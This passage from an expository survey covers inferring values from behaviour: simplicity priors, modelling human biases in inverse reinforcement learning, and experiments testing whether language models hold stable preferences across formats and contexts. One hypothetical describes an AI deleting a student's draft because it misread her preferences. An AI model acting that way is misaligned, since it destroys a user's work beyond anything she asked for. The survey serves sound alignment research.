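| Pick exactly these four, in this order | 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 1 |

The empty goal has the shortest description, but every policy satisfies it perfectly, so the formula gives it no credit for Alice's behaviour. "Avoid red things" scores badly because Alice's policy fails at it as badly as any policy could. The formula can therefore distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse, which neither simplicity alone nor maximum entropy goal-directedness could do.

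The last row of the table shows a weakness in the method, which is that a goal that merely copies the behaviour is never penalised, however many actions it lists. Naming one of N actions takes about log₂ N bits, which divides the prior by N. It also makes the goal N times harder for a random policy to achieve, which multiplies the weight by N, so the two effects cancel. One slip can put the copying goal ahead of the sensible one. If Alice's fourth pick is a lime, 13 in 256 random policies would do at least as well as she does at picking red things, and the weight of the goal of picking red things falls from 8 to 0.6.

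A longer record helps rule out goals that just list Alice's picks, because consistent success at picking red things keeps adding weight to the goal "pick red things". But the copying goal can also be "do whatever this program does", where the program is Alice's own policy, including her slips. Suppose the program takes 100 bits to describe. That length stays fixed as the record grows, while each further pick multiplies the goal's weight by 16. If three quarters of her picks are red, this goal overtakes "pick red things" after about 30 picks. Similarly, once a record of someone's life holds more information than a description of her brain, the goal favoured by the formula could be to act exactly as her brain makes her act.

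The proposed remedy is to draw the random policies from a simplicity prior too, so that shorter programs are more likely. Alice's policy then has a probability of about 2^−100 of being drawn, however long the record is. Copying it can gain a factor of at most about 2^100, which the 100-bit penalty cancels.

This brings back a difficulty that Orseau and colleagues had with devices: a program that works out what best serves U takes only slightly more bits than U itself, and no policy does better. Random draws would hit on it often enough to cancel almost all the credit for any goal. Kosoy had met this problem in earlier work on goal-directedness, and dealt with it by charging programs for running time and memory as well as length. A short program could find the best chess move by brute force, but it would take an impossibly long time. Programs that play well and run quickly are much more complex,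 so strong play is still evidence of wanting to win. (Kosoy later found a version that doesn't charge for computation, but it relies on beliefs about the world so broad that no program can plan perfectly for them.)

In that earlier work, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if every policy that serves the goal equally well is at least g more complex than the goal and the agent's beliefs combined. A goal that copies the policy is as complex as the policy, so it gives a g of about zero. Kosoy conjectured that if two goals both gave a high enough g, a plan that was best for one would be almost best for the other, which would nearly settle what the agent wants. She suspected that the exact statement needed repair. If some version is true, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would largely disappear for very capable agents.

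People's systematic mistakes remain a problem. Suppose the dieter orders fruit a day ahead ten times and takes cake at the table ten times. Half of his 20 choices are healthy, and 59% of policies that choose at random would be at least as healthy. Only about one in a million would match "fruit a day ahead, cake at the table". Under the formula, his impatience therefore counts as a taste unless that taste takes at least 19 more bits to describe than a preference for health does. Drawing the policies from a simplicity prior would shrink the gap, because his routine is a very short program, but it would not make health the better explanation.

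Kosoy uses the formula in *Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance* (PreDCA), a theoretical design for an AI that works out what its user wants without being told. The AI first looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on and, as Soto notes, may include that person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable. The AI then picks out the user from these agents, for example by requiring a close causal link to itself and a human level of skill. Finally, it infers the user's utility function from what the user did before the AI existed, so that it can't make its task easier by changing what the user wants.

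Soto hopes that simpler utility functions will tend to leave out the user's biases, but they may leave out refinements too. For example, one possible goal is happiness measured by certain chemicals in the brain, and a more refined one is happiness of a kind that people would endorse on reflection, which presumably rules out keeping their brains in vats. An ordinary person's behaviour promotes both far better than random behaviour does, and by about the same margin. If the cruder goal is 50 bits shorter, the formula favours it by about 10¹⁵ to 1. People give evidence against the cruder goal when they refuse a drug that would make them feel happy, but a record of ordinary life contains few such choices and none about vats. Soto also notes that the plan needs present people's utility functions to leave room for later moral development, unless we are content to fix today's values permanently.

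### Writing known biases into the choice rule

Most work on inferring preferences still doesn't model impatience like the dieter's. According to Rawat and Rust, both economists and computer scientists assume that people maximise expected reward. An observer who knows what kinds of mistakes people make can instead include those mistakes in the choice rule.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) separates values from false beliefs and impatience. Its impatient agents divide the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient they are. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so a month ahead the agent would rather wait the extra day for $110.

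Such an agent may or may not anticipate its own impatience. In their main example, the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A "naive" agent takes this route expecting to reach the café, but stops for doughnuts. A "sophisticated" agent predicts that it would stop, so it takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The observer starts with a uniform prior over the agent's utilities, its beliefs, its k, its level of random error, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior for all of them. If the agent takes the short route and ends up with doughnuts, either its choices are very noisy or it is naive. A naive agent must value the café more than doughnuts, since it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. If the longer route passes a closed noodle shop, an agent that takes it may instead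 have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues then considered an agent that ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one. Under a model without impatience, the agent prefers doughnuts and the café trip is noise. Their model, which allows for impatience, gave a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café. They showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% judged that the agent prefers the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is little evidence that most people would make that judgment.

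In their other experiments, they told 120 people that the agent knew which restaurants were open, and showed them earlier trips suggesting that it liked the café. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the short route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the long one. Another 71 people, who had none of this information, wrote their own explanations, and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model ranked the explanations in much the same way. So people do explain behaviour by systematic mistakes, but they need background information that gives them a reason to.

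Evans and colleagues used the people's judgements as the standard of correctness here, but they would like future work to replace that standard. The model's agreement with those judgements shows that it is built on the same assumptions people make about each other. One of these is the normative assumption that an agent's utilities before discounting represent what it really wants. On this view, the dieter's choice a day ahead is correct and his choice at the table is a mistake. Someone who thought he also valued enjoying the present could use the same mathematics and call neither choice a mistake.

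A model that assumes the wrong bias can be worse than one that assumes none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work. If the only bias in the observer's model is impatience, it may infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and an AI acting on this might delete her draft so that she could write it again. Even knowing the bias exactly isn't always enough to infer an agent's values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that behaviour only partly determines the reward functions of agents with non-exponential discounting.

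### Inattention or indifference

A driver who goes over a patch of ice may not mind the risk, or may not have noticed the ice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who consider only some of the objects in front of them when they plan. Each driver weighs how useful it is to attend to an object against the mental effort, and may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring objects of that kind. The observer knows the driver's reward function and infers the habits.

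They simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid, each with a different mix of habits, and recorded 125 trips for each. The method recovered habits about ice and traffic cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone, so they had good reason to attend to parked cars whatever their habits. On traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, the method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each.

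Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether a preference for driving on ice could explain behaviour caused by inattention. They fitted a model to the behaviour of a driver who tended to overlook ice. The model assumed perfect attention, a reward for driving on ice, an adjustable discount factor and random errors. The inattentive driver crossed each of two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed mainly the first, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached its destination. So a systematic mistake can produce behaviour that a simple change of values doesn't reproduce. However, the test allowed only a few kinds of extra reward, and a more flexible reward function might have fitted better. Banerjee and colleagues leave the harder task of inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

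*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tries to distinguish inattention from indifference by having the robot ask for more demonstrations. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup across a room and pays no attention to how close the cup comes to a laptop. The robot asks for another demonstration with the laptop in mind. The model uses the same reward function for both demonstrations but gives each feature its own β. In the second demonstration, β is high for the features the robot asked about and low for the others. If the person now keeps the cup away from the laptop, the robot can attribute the first demonstration to inattention. If the person still carries the cup over the laptop, indifference becomes more likely. This assumes that the request changes what the person pays attention to but not how much they care about it.

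A similar idea applies when people's judgements of an AI's answers are used as the reward for training it. Earlier methods set β separately for each annotator, type of feedback or situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that β should also depend on the individual judgement. If a question tends to bring out a bias, lowering β for every judgement on it also discounts the judgements of people who avoided the bias.

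### Learning the mistakes from tasks with known goals

An observer who doesn't know what mistakes to expect could learn them from choices where the agent's goal is known. Suppose we are confident that the dieter wants more money. If he takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, that goal doesn't explain his choice, so the explanation must lie in his planner. We can then estimate his impatience and apply the same estimate to his choice of dessert.

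Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, each containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some agents were perfect planners, and others were short-sighted, impatient (naive or sophisticated), overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also came in a version that made random errors. The observer learned in two stages:

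1. On 7,000 grids with known rewards, train a neural network to predict the agent's policy from the grid and its rewards. The network becomes a model of the planner.
2. On 1,000 grids with unknown rewards, keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards until it predicts the agent's policy.

Another method doesn't require known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the real agent's behaviour. This assumes that the agent is close to rational.

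To score each method, they computed an optimal plan for the rewards it inferred, then measured the true reward that plan earned as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table averages these scores over the six agents of each kind.

| How the observer models the planner | Agents without random errors | Agents with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be perfect | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to follow softmax | 75% | 85% |
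| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network adjusted from a perfect start | 87% | 86% |
| Network adjusted from an arbitrary start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning, no network | 96% | 48% |

The network trained without either known rewards or a near-rational start inferred rewards that were almost useless, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, that network predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 62% for the network trained on known rewards.

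Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was much smaller than the loss from using a network instead of exact planning. They based this on the perfect agent, for which exact planning scored 98% and the network trained on known rewards scored 87%. This comparison favours exact planning, which they had built for a perfect agent. Across all twelve agents, exact planning averaged 72% and the network 90%.

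The grids were also an easy test of separating values from biases. Exact planning scored 96% on agents without random errors, even though it ignored the biases that five of the six had. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, which is enough to score well. The dieter would be a harder case, because he keeps ending up with the dessert he would be better off without.

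Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the planner and train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The method came close to the maximum score for every type of agent on Shah and colleagues' grids. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal, after training the network on 1,280 tasks with known rewards. In one version, the demonstrator circled the mirror image of the goal and never approached the goal itself. The inferred rewards still produced a score of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true rewards, where 1 means staying exactly at the goal. In another, the demonstrator gestured towards where an object should go but never picked it up. The method scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true rewards, and three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less.

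In the mirror-image test, the method can distinguish an agent from its reverse if it has a few hundred tasks with known rewards, which a simplicity prior alone can't do. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, the score fell to 0.50. The method can also infer rewards that are wrongly high in situations the training data didn't cover, and a robot that maximises those rewards will find those situations. It also assumes that the new behaviour comes from the same kind of demonstrator as the training data. Shah and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption for people, who probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, the dieter may be impatient about cake but patient about money.

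Applying the method to people also requires examples in which their goals are already known. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that an experimenter who collects such examples must have inferred the goals somehow. If the experimenter misjudged people's biases in doing so, the network will learn the same mistake, and its results will seem to confirm it. The method works best where the goal is beyond dispute, as when a driver wants to avoid hitting things.

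### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Biases can help an observer learn what people want. Suppose the observer knows that the dieter counts the harm of cake as 6 and wants to know how much pleasure it gives him. If a patient man always eats fruit, the observer learns only that his pleasure from cake is below 6. The dieter gives the future half its proper weight, so taking cake at the table shows that his pleasure is above 3, and ordering fruit a day ahead shows that it is below 6. But if the observer thinks the dieter is patient and makes random errors, choosing cake half the time suggests that he likes both desserts equally, which would put the pleasure at 6 instead of the 4 in the original example.

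Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness, overestimating one's control over events and random error, each at various strengths. When the observer knew the exact kind and strength, seven of the eight, at their most helpful strengths, revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did. Optimism revealed the most, and the one exception was a distorted response to gains and losses. Many other settings made inference worse.

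They found the same effect in a simulated driver merging into traffic. There were four possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer's typical probability for the true reward function was still 25%, because the driver merged in much the same way under all four. It rose to 44% for a driver who planned five steps ahead and 50% for one who planned three. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed would leave the road to overtake, which let the observer infer that preference.

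*Human irrationality* also proves that softmax behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect choice, because errors show how close in value the rejected options were. Uncertainty about the facts can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who must choose between two options without knowing which is right, and proves that their preferences are easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 10% considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, all sensible doctors would act alike, so their choices wouldn't reveal this trade-off. The result extends to some people who don't choose optimally.

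None of this helps an observer who has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated irrational agents as rational ones with random errors (the softmax assumption), the inferences were sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. But a roughly correct model was often good enough. A model with the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength usually gave better inferences than the softmax assumption, as did a model that confused two forms of short-sightedness. For the dieter, this suggests that knowing he is impatient matters more than knowing whether he values the future at a half or a third of the present.

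### Looking inside the agent

An observer who can read an agent's program doesn't have to rely on behaviour alone. Armstrong gives an example of a normative assumption for this case. Search the program for

1. a part that takes in everything that has happened so far and returns a number,
2. a part that takes in the first part and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action, and
3. a guarantee that the agent always acts by running the second part on the first.

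If the search finds all three, treat the first part as the agent's reward function. If it doesn't, return a reward of zero everywhere.

These instructions would fit on a page, but the reward function they find could be vastly longer, because the agent's own program supplies the detail. So the assumption needed to find the reasonable division of behaviour into values and mistakes can be short even if the division itself is very complex. The simplicity prior can't use this detail, because the prior is the same whichever program the agent actually runs.

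The search won't work on every program, because no general procedure can check for properties like these in all possible programs, and a programmer could disguise the parts. The search can also return a penalty labelled as a reward, if the second part picks the action that makes the number as small as possible. Requiring the second part to maximise the number easily fixes this, but that requirement is another normative assumption.

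Armstrong expects the search to return zero on a human brain, which probably doesn't divide so neatly. He hopes for a longer set of instructions, designed only for people, for examining how they model the world and themselves and combining the preferences found there. Such instructions might use the fact that the dieter, while eating the cake, expects to regret it. They would still need a rule for whether his regret tomorrow counts for more than his pleasure now, and a complete map of his brain would not settle that.

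## Tests for stable values in language models

A language model is a program trained to continue text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Unlike with a shopper, an observer can ask a model the same question thousands of times without it remembering its earlier answers and, for some models, can read off the exact probability of each answer.

Suppose a model nearly always picks saving a life over receiving money. It may have *shared values*, one set that it applies everywhere with some noise. It may have *context-dependent values*, and rank outcomes differently when writing a news article than a Reddit post. Or it may have learned from text how people usually answer such questions, so that the ranking exists in its *answers only* and affects nothing else it does.

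These explanations differ in how widely values or a ranking must carry over. Shared values must carry over to every task and wording. Context-dependent values must stay stable within a context, like Poschl's value profiles, but can differ between contexts. If there are only answers, with no values behind them, the ranking must carry over only to more questions of the same kind.

### Fitting utilities to choices between pairs

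In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used a statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a fresh draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assumes that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. This gives

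P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. It works much like the softmax rule for two options, with Gaussian noise instead of Gumbel noise.

Suppose a model picks "100 elephants saved" over "no change" 69% of the time, and "a cure for Alzheimer's" over the elephants 84% of the time. If the noise is the same for every outcome and the square root equals 1, the gaps in utility are 0.5 and 1.0. If "no change" has a utility of 0, the elephants have 0.5 and the cure has 1.5. The model should then pick the cure over "no change" 93% of the time, because Φ(1.5) = 0.93. If it did so only 60% of the time, these utilities would be wrong.

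Researchers also use the utilities to calculate exchange rates. Here the cure is worth three times as much as the elephants, but only because "no change" is set to zero. Adding 1 to every utility would lower the ratio to 1.7 without changing any of the choices. The method also treats how reliably a model picks an option as a measure of how strongly it prefers that option. A model that always picks eleven lives over ten would therefore appear to value eleven enormously more than ten.

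Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answered more decisively and made fewer cyclic choices, such as picking x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The absence of cycles is good evidence of a stable ranking within this format. It isn't evidence that the model has few values, since the Thurstone fit gives every outcome its own μ and σ, and a model with 500 unrelated likes and dislikes would pass the test. It also doesn't rule out the answers-only explanation. People broadly agree that curing a disease is better than receiving a parrot, and a larger model should reproduce that common ranking more accurately.

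### When the format changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the response options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could therefore appear to share one country's opinions in one format and a different country's in another. A model's agreement with a country on some topics also poorly predicted its agreement on others.

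In a case study, Khan and colleagues found that the main results of Mazeika and colleagues did not hold when indifference was an allowed answer. Forced choice can make a tie look like a preference. If a model is indifferent between saving ten people in the United States and ten in Nigeria, but always breaks the tie the same way, the Thurstone fit will show a large gap between their utilities. Always answering "A" has the opposite effect, because combining the two orders of the options gives 50%, which looks like indifference.

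But a model may also say it is indifferent because its developers trained it to avoid ranking nationalities. To help distinguish indifference from a hidden preference, the observer could offer a choice between ten lives in one country and eleven in the other, then swap the countries. A model that was only breaking a tie should pick the eleven both times, while one with a real preference should sometimes give up the extra life.

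The dispute over whether language models have stable values is partly about measurement, like the dispute over whether Converse's voters had real attitudes. If a model has the same values across formats and each format adds its own error, averaging its answers over many formats should reveal those values. If the answers reflect only the format, the average will depend on which formats the observer included.

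### The same choice in five writing tasks

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that the utilities they measured stayed stable under rewording, translation and new option labels. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) changed the task. In four conditions, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to choose between two outcomes for it. In a fifth, neutral condition, the model saw only the question. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

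The 50 outcomes covered human lives, animals, money, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own survival. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order in each of the five contexts, for a total of 122,500 votes per model. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Trhlik and colleagues fitted separate Thurstone utilities for each context, with the utility of "no change" fixed at zero.

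The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between two contexts and an average shift of 2.5 places out of 50. But the list included outcomes as different as nuclear war and a gift of money, so many of the comparisons were easy. Among the outcomes about human lives, the average correlation was 0.88, and it fell to 0.71 between each model's two most different contexts. On average, 61% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts.

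Exchange rates varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This factor was about 1.9 for human life against money, and it averaged at least 38 for the most extreme 5% of pairs. However, an exchange rate becomes unstable when one of the utilities is close to zero. For example, raising an outcome's utility from 0.05 to 0.5 changes its exchange rate with every other outcome tenfold.

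Comparing the highest of five estimates with the lowest also exaggerates the effect of a single change of context, which typically shifted an estimate by a factor of 1.55. Each outcome appeared in 980 votes per context, so random error probably explains little of the median shift.

A separate test on rankings of 15 countries gives better evidence that the shifts are systematic. Changing the context had a significant effect on Llama 3.3 70B in 22 of 60 comparisons. Paraphrasing the question had one in 3 of 30, and changing the randomness of the model's output had one in 8 of 150, about what chance would produce.

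Shared values can explain this pattern if they are adjusted for each context, but not if they vary only by random noise. A hierarchical prior would let the observer estimate the size of the adjustments, which on these data would be small for the whole list and larger for comparisons between lives. The adjustments could still matter a great deal. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

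The shifts could also come from the model's guess about what its user wants. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would choose, and Trhlik and colleagues say their experiment can't separate this from a change in preferences. Researchers could test this by asking the model, in the neutral condition, what a typical Reddit user would pick. If those predictions accounted for the whole shift, explaining it wouldn't require a change in the model's values.

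More capable models may be better at adapting to context. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least, but five models are too few to establish a trend. A model can become more consistent within one format without becoming more consistent across contexts.

### Offering preferred outcomes as incentives

An agent that cares about an outcome should be willing to act to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted Thurstone utilities to each model's choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and no model scored below 0.889 in any of the four areas.

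The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Zhou and Ackerman compared work done for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with work done for one in the bottom third. Three language models judged 8,400 pairs without knowing which outcome the prompt had offered.

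| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The upper end of its confidence interval is 53.6%, so any average effect of preferred outcomes is probably less than about a seventh of the effect of asking for more effort. The models could do better work, since asking for more effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

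The answers-only explanation predicts this. Context-dependent values could also produce it, if the ranking applies when a model chooses between outcomes but not when it writes. The shared-values explanation needs an extra assumption, for example that the models did not believe in the sponsor. That would matter because, as with Miriam's vaccination, the incentive depends on the value of the outcome multiplied by how much the model expects its effort to change the chance of that outcome. A model may also have learned to do work of the same quality whatever is at stake, as we would want a good surgeon to do.

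The models did worse work when the outcome was harmful, which shows that they didn't ignore the sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse work may be a mild form of refusal.

A fairer test of shared values would make the link between action and outcome certain. For instance, an agent managing a budget could send money directly to one of two causes as part of a larger job, without being asked which it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier experiments in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. They did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

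### Reading the probabilities directly

When a language model answers with one token, it gives each possible token a score, called a *logit*, and normally turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. Someone inferring a person's values from their choices has to assume this rule, but in a language model it is part of the program. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) therefore treat the logits as utilities and test whether they behave as utilities should.

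In one study, twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. The choice probabilities came from the logits of the seven models with public weights and were estimated for the other five, mostly from repeated answers. After averaging over the two orders of the options, some results were close to textbook rationality. Every model gave a higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Most models had very few cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although Claude 4.5 Haiku was inconsistent in 14% of the relevant triples.

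The models did much worse on features that should make no difference. When options A and B were the same portfolio, several models, including Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, put almost all the probability on one label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both should leave the odds between the first two unchanged. Scores on this test ranged from 0.92 (the odds shifted by about 17%) to 0.12 (a fifteenfold shift).

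Position had no effect on the final choice when one portfolio was better in both respects. When the two were about equally attractive, the seven public models chose the same position again in 42% of cases after the options swapped places. A public model gives the same logits every time it sees the same prompt, so random noise can't explain this. To keep the assumption of shared values, the observer has to attribute the effect of position to the planner, as Buchanan and Foster do when they average over both orders. That is a mild normative assumption, since it's hard to see why anyone would value a portfolio for being called A. The effect of position also shows that knowing the softmax rule doesn't reveal the whole planner.

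Buchanan and Foster then estimated how much each model dislikes risk, using

value = return − r × (return² + standard deviation²)

Every model had a positive r, so all of them were risk-averse. The next table gives r when the same choices were presented as a compact table or in slightly different sentences.

| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
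| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

A portfolio that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15% has a higher value than one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30% if r is above 0.0077. The estimates of r imply that Ministral would choose the safer portfolio under the original wording and the riskier one under the other two wordings, while Gemma 4 would choose the riskier one under all three. A single stable attitude to risk therefore describes Gemma 4 reasonably well in this setting, but it describes Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B poorly.

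Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. With a target r of 0.0045, the method recovered 0.00456 from portfolio choices that the model had not seen in training. This shows that the method can find a stable value when there is one. A useful next step would be to reword the questions for the trained model, or ask it about insurance instead of portfolios. If the estimate stayed near 0.0045, the large shifts in the untrained models would be better evidence that they lack a stable attitude. The main experiment covers only immediate one-token answers. In four models that could reason first, r rose in two and fell in two.

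### Questionnaires against games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate a model's values and its planner together. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner, whose strategy the prompt disclosed. The players could pay into a common fund, pay to prevent a shared loss, or take from a stock that might collapse. Their actions also affected an environmental score. The researchers assume the utility function

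U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × (payoff gap) + v × environmental score

The weights m and v can't be negative, and m, v and the size of e add up to 1. This fixes the scale, which would otherwise be impossible to separate from β. The planner has five parameters: β, a discount factor, how often the model looks only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat its last action, and how often it acts at random.

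The prior is uniform over the sizes of the three weights and over altruism, a, but it favours good planning. Its mean discount factor is 0.8, and its mean rate of one-step planning is only one fifth. If a low contribution could reflect either selfishness or short-sightedness, the prior therefore favours selfishness as the explanation.

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five new, in which the models made one-off choices such as how to divide money. With no instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in these tests, so a was about 0.5. In every game, however, a was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was also much lower than in the tests.

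The difference matters for behaviour. Suppose each token paid into the fund costs the player 0.6 tokens and gives the partner 0.8. If we ignore the payoff gap and the environment, a player with a = 0.5 should contribute everything, and one with a = 0 should contribute nothing. Across all three games, the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. This happened even in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for, so poor long-term planning can't be the whole explanation.

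This is strong evidence against a single set of weights for both the tests and the games. Context-dependent values fit better, since altruism was low in all three games. But the models might also have treated the tests as questions about kindness and the games as contests to win. Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way. Presenting a single round of a game as a test question, with the same payoffs, would show whether the wording or the strategic situation explains the difference in altruism.

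Another experiment used prompts to set what the models should care about, based on 23 profiles with known target weights. The estimates correlated with the targets at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the tests. But some instructions did not have the same effect in every game. For models told to care only about the environment, estimates of v averaged 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.42 in the game about a shared stock.

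Estimates from one game also correlated well with estimates from another, but this is less impressive because the models had the same instructions in both. Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as well as assuming that the model acted perfectly on its instructions. But the researchers transferred the values and the planner together, so some of the success could come from habits such as repeating the last action. Transferring only the values, and refitting the planner in the new game, would better test whether the values carry over. Abels and colleagues accept that joint estimation doesn't guarantee a unique separation between preferences and decision-making, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests.

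### Predicting behaviour in an unfamiliar format

A high score on held-out pairs says little about which explanation is right, because all three predict it. They differ when the observer uses the fitted utilities to predict something less similar:

| What the observer predicts | Shared values | Context-dependent values | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs in the same format | Works | Works | Works |
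| Ratings or advice in the same context | Works | Works | May fail |
| Choices in a new context | Works | Works only in part | May fail |
| Actions when nobody asks for a preference | Works | Works within the context | Fails |

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a test of this kind for beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as patients who might have kidney disease, and asked for 16 outputs about each case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. For each case, they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others.

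For the most capable models, this number explained roughly 60–90% of the variation in the outputs it was used to predict. It still worked well on questions whose framing or subject area was not in the statistical model's training data. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the results. A prior for few values also needs this kind of evidence. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

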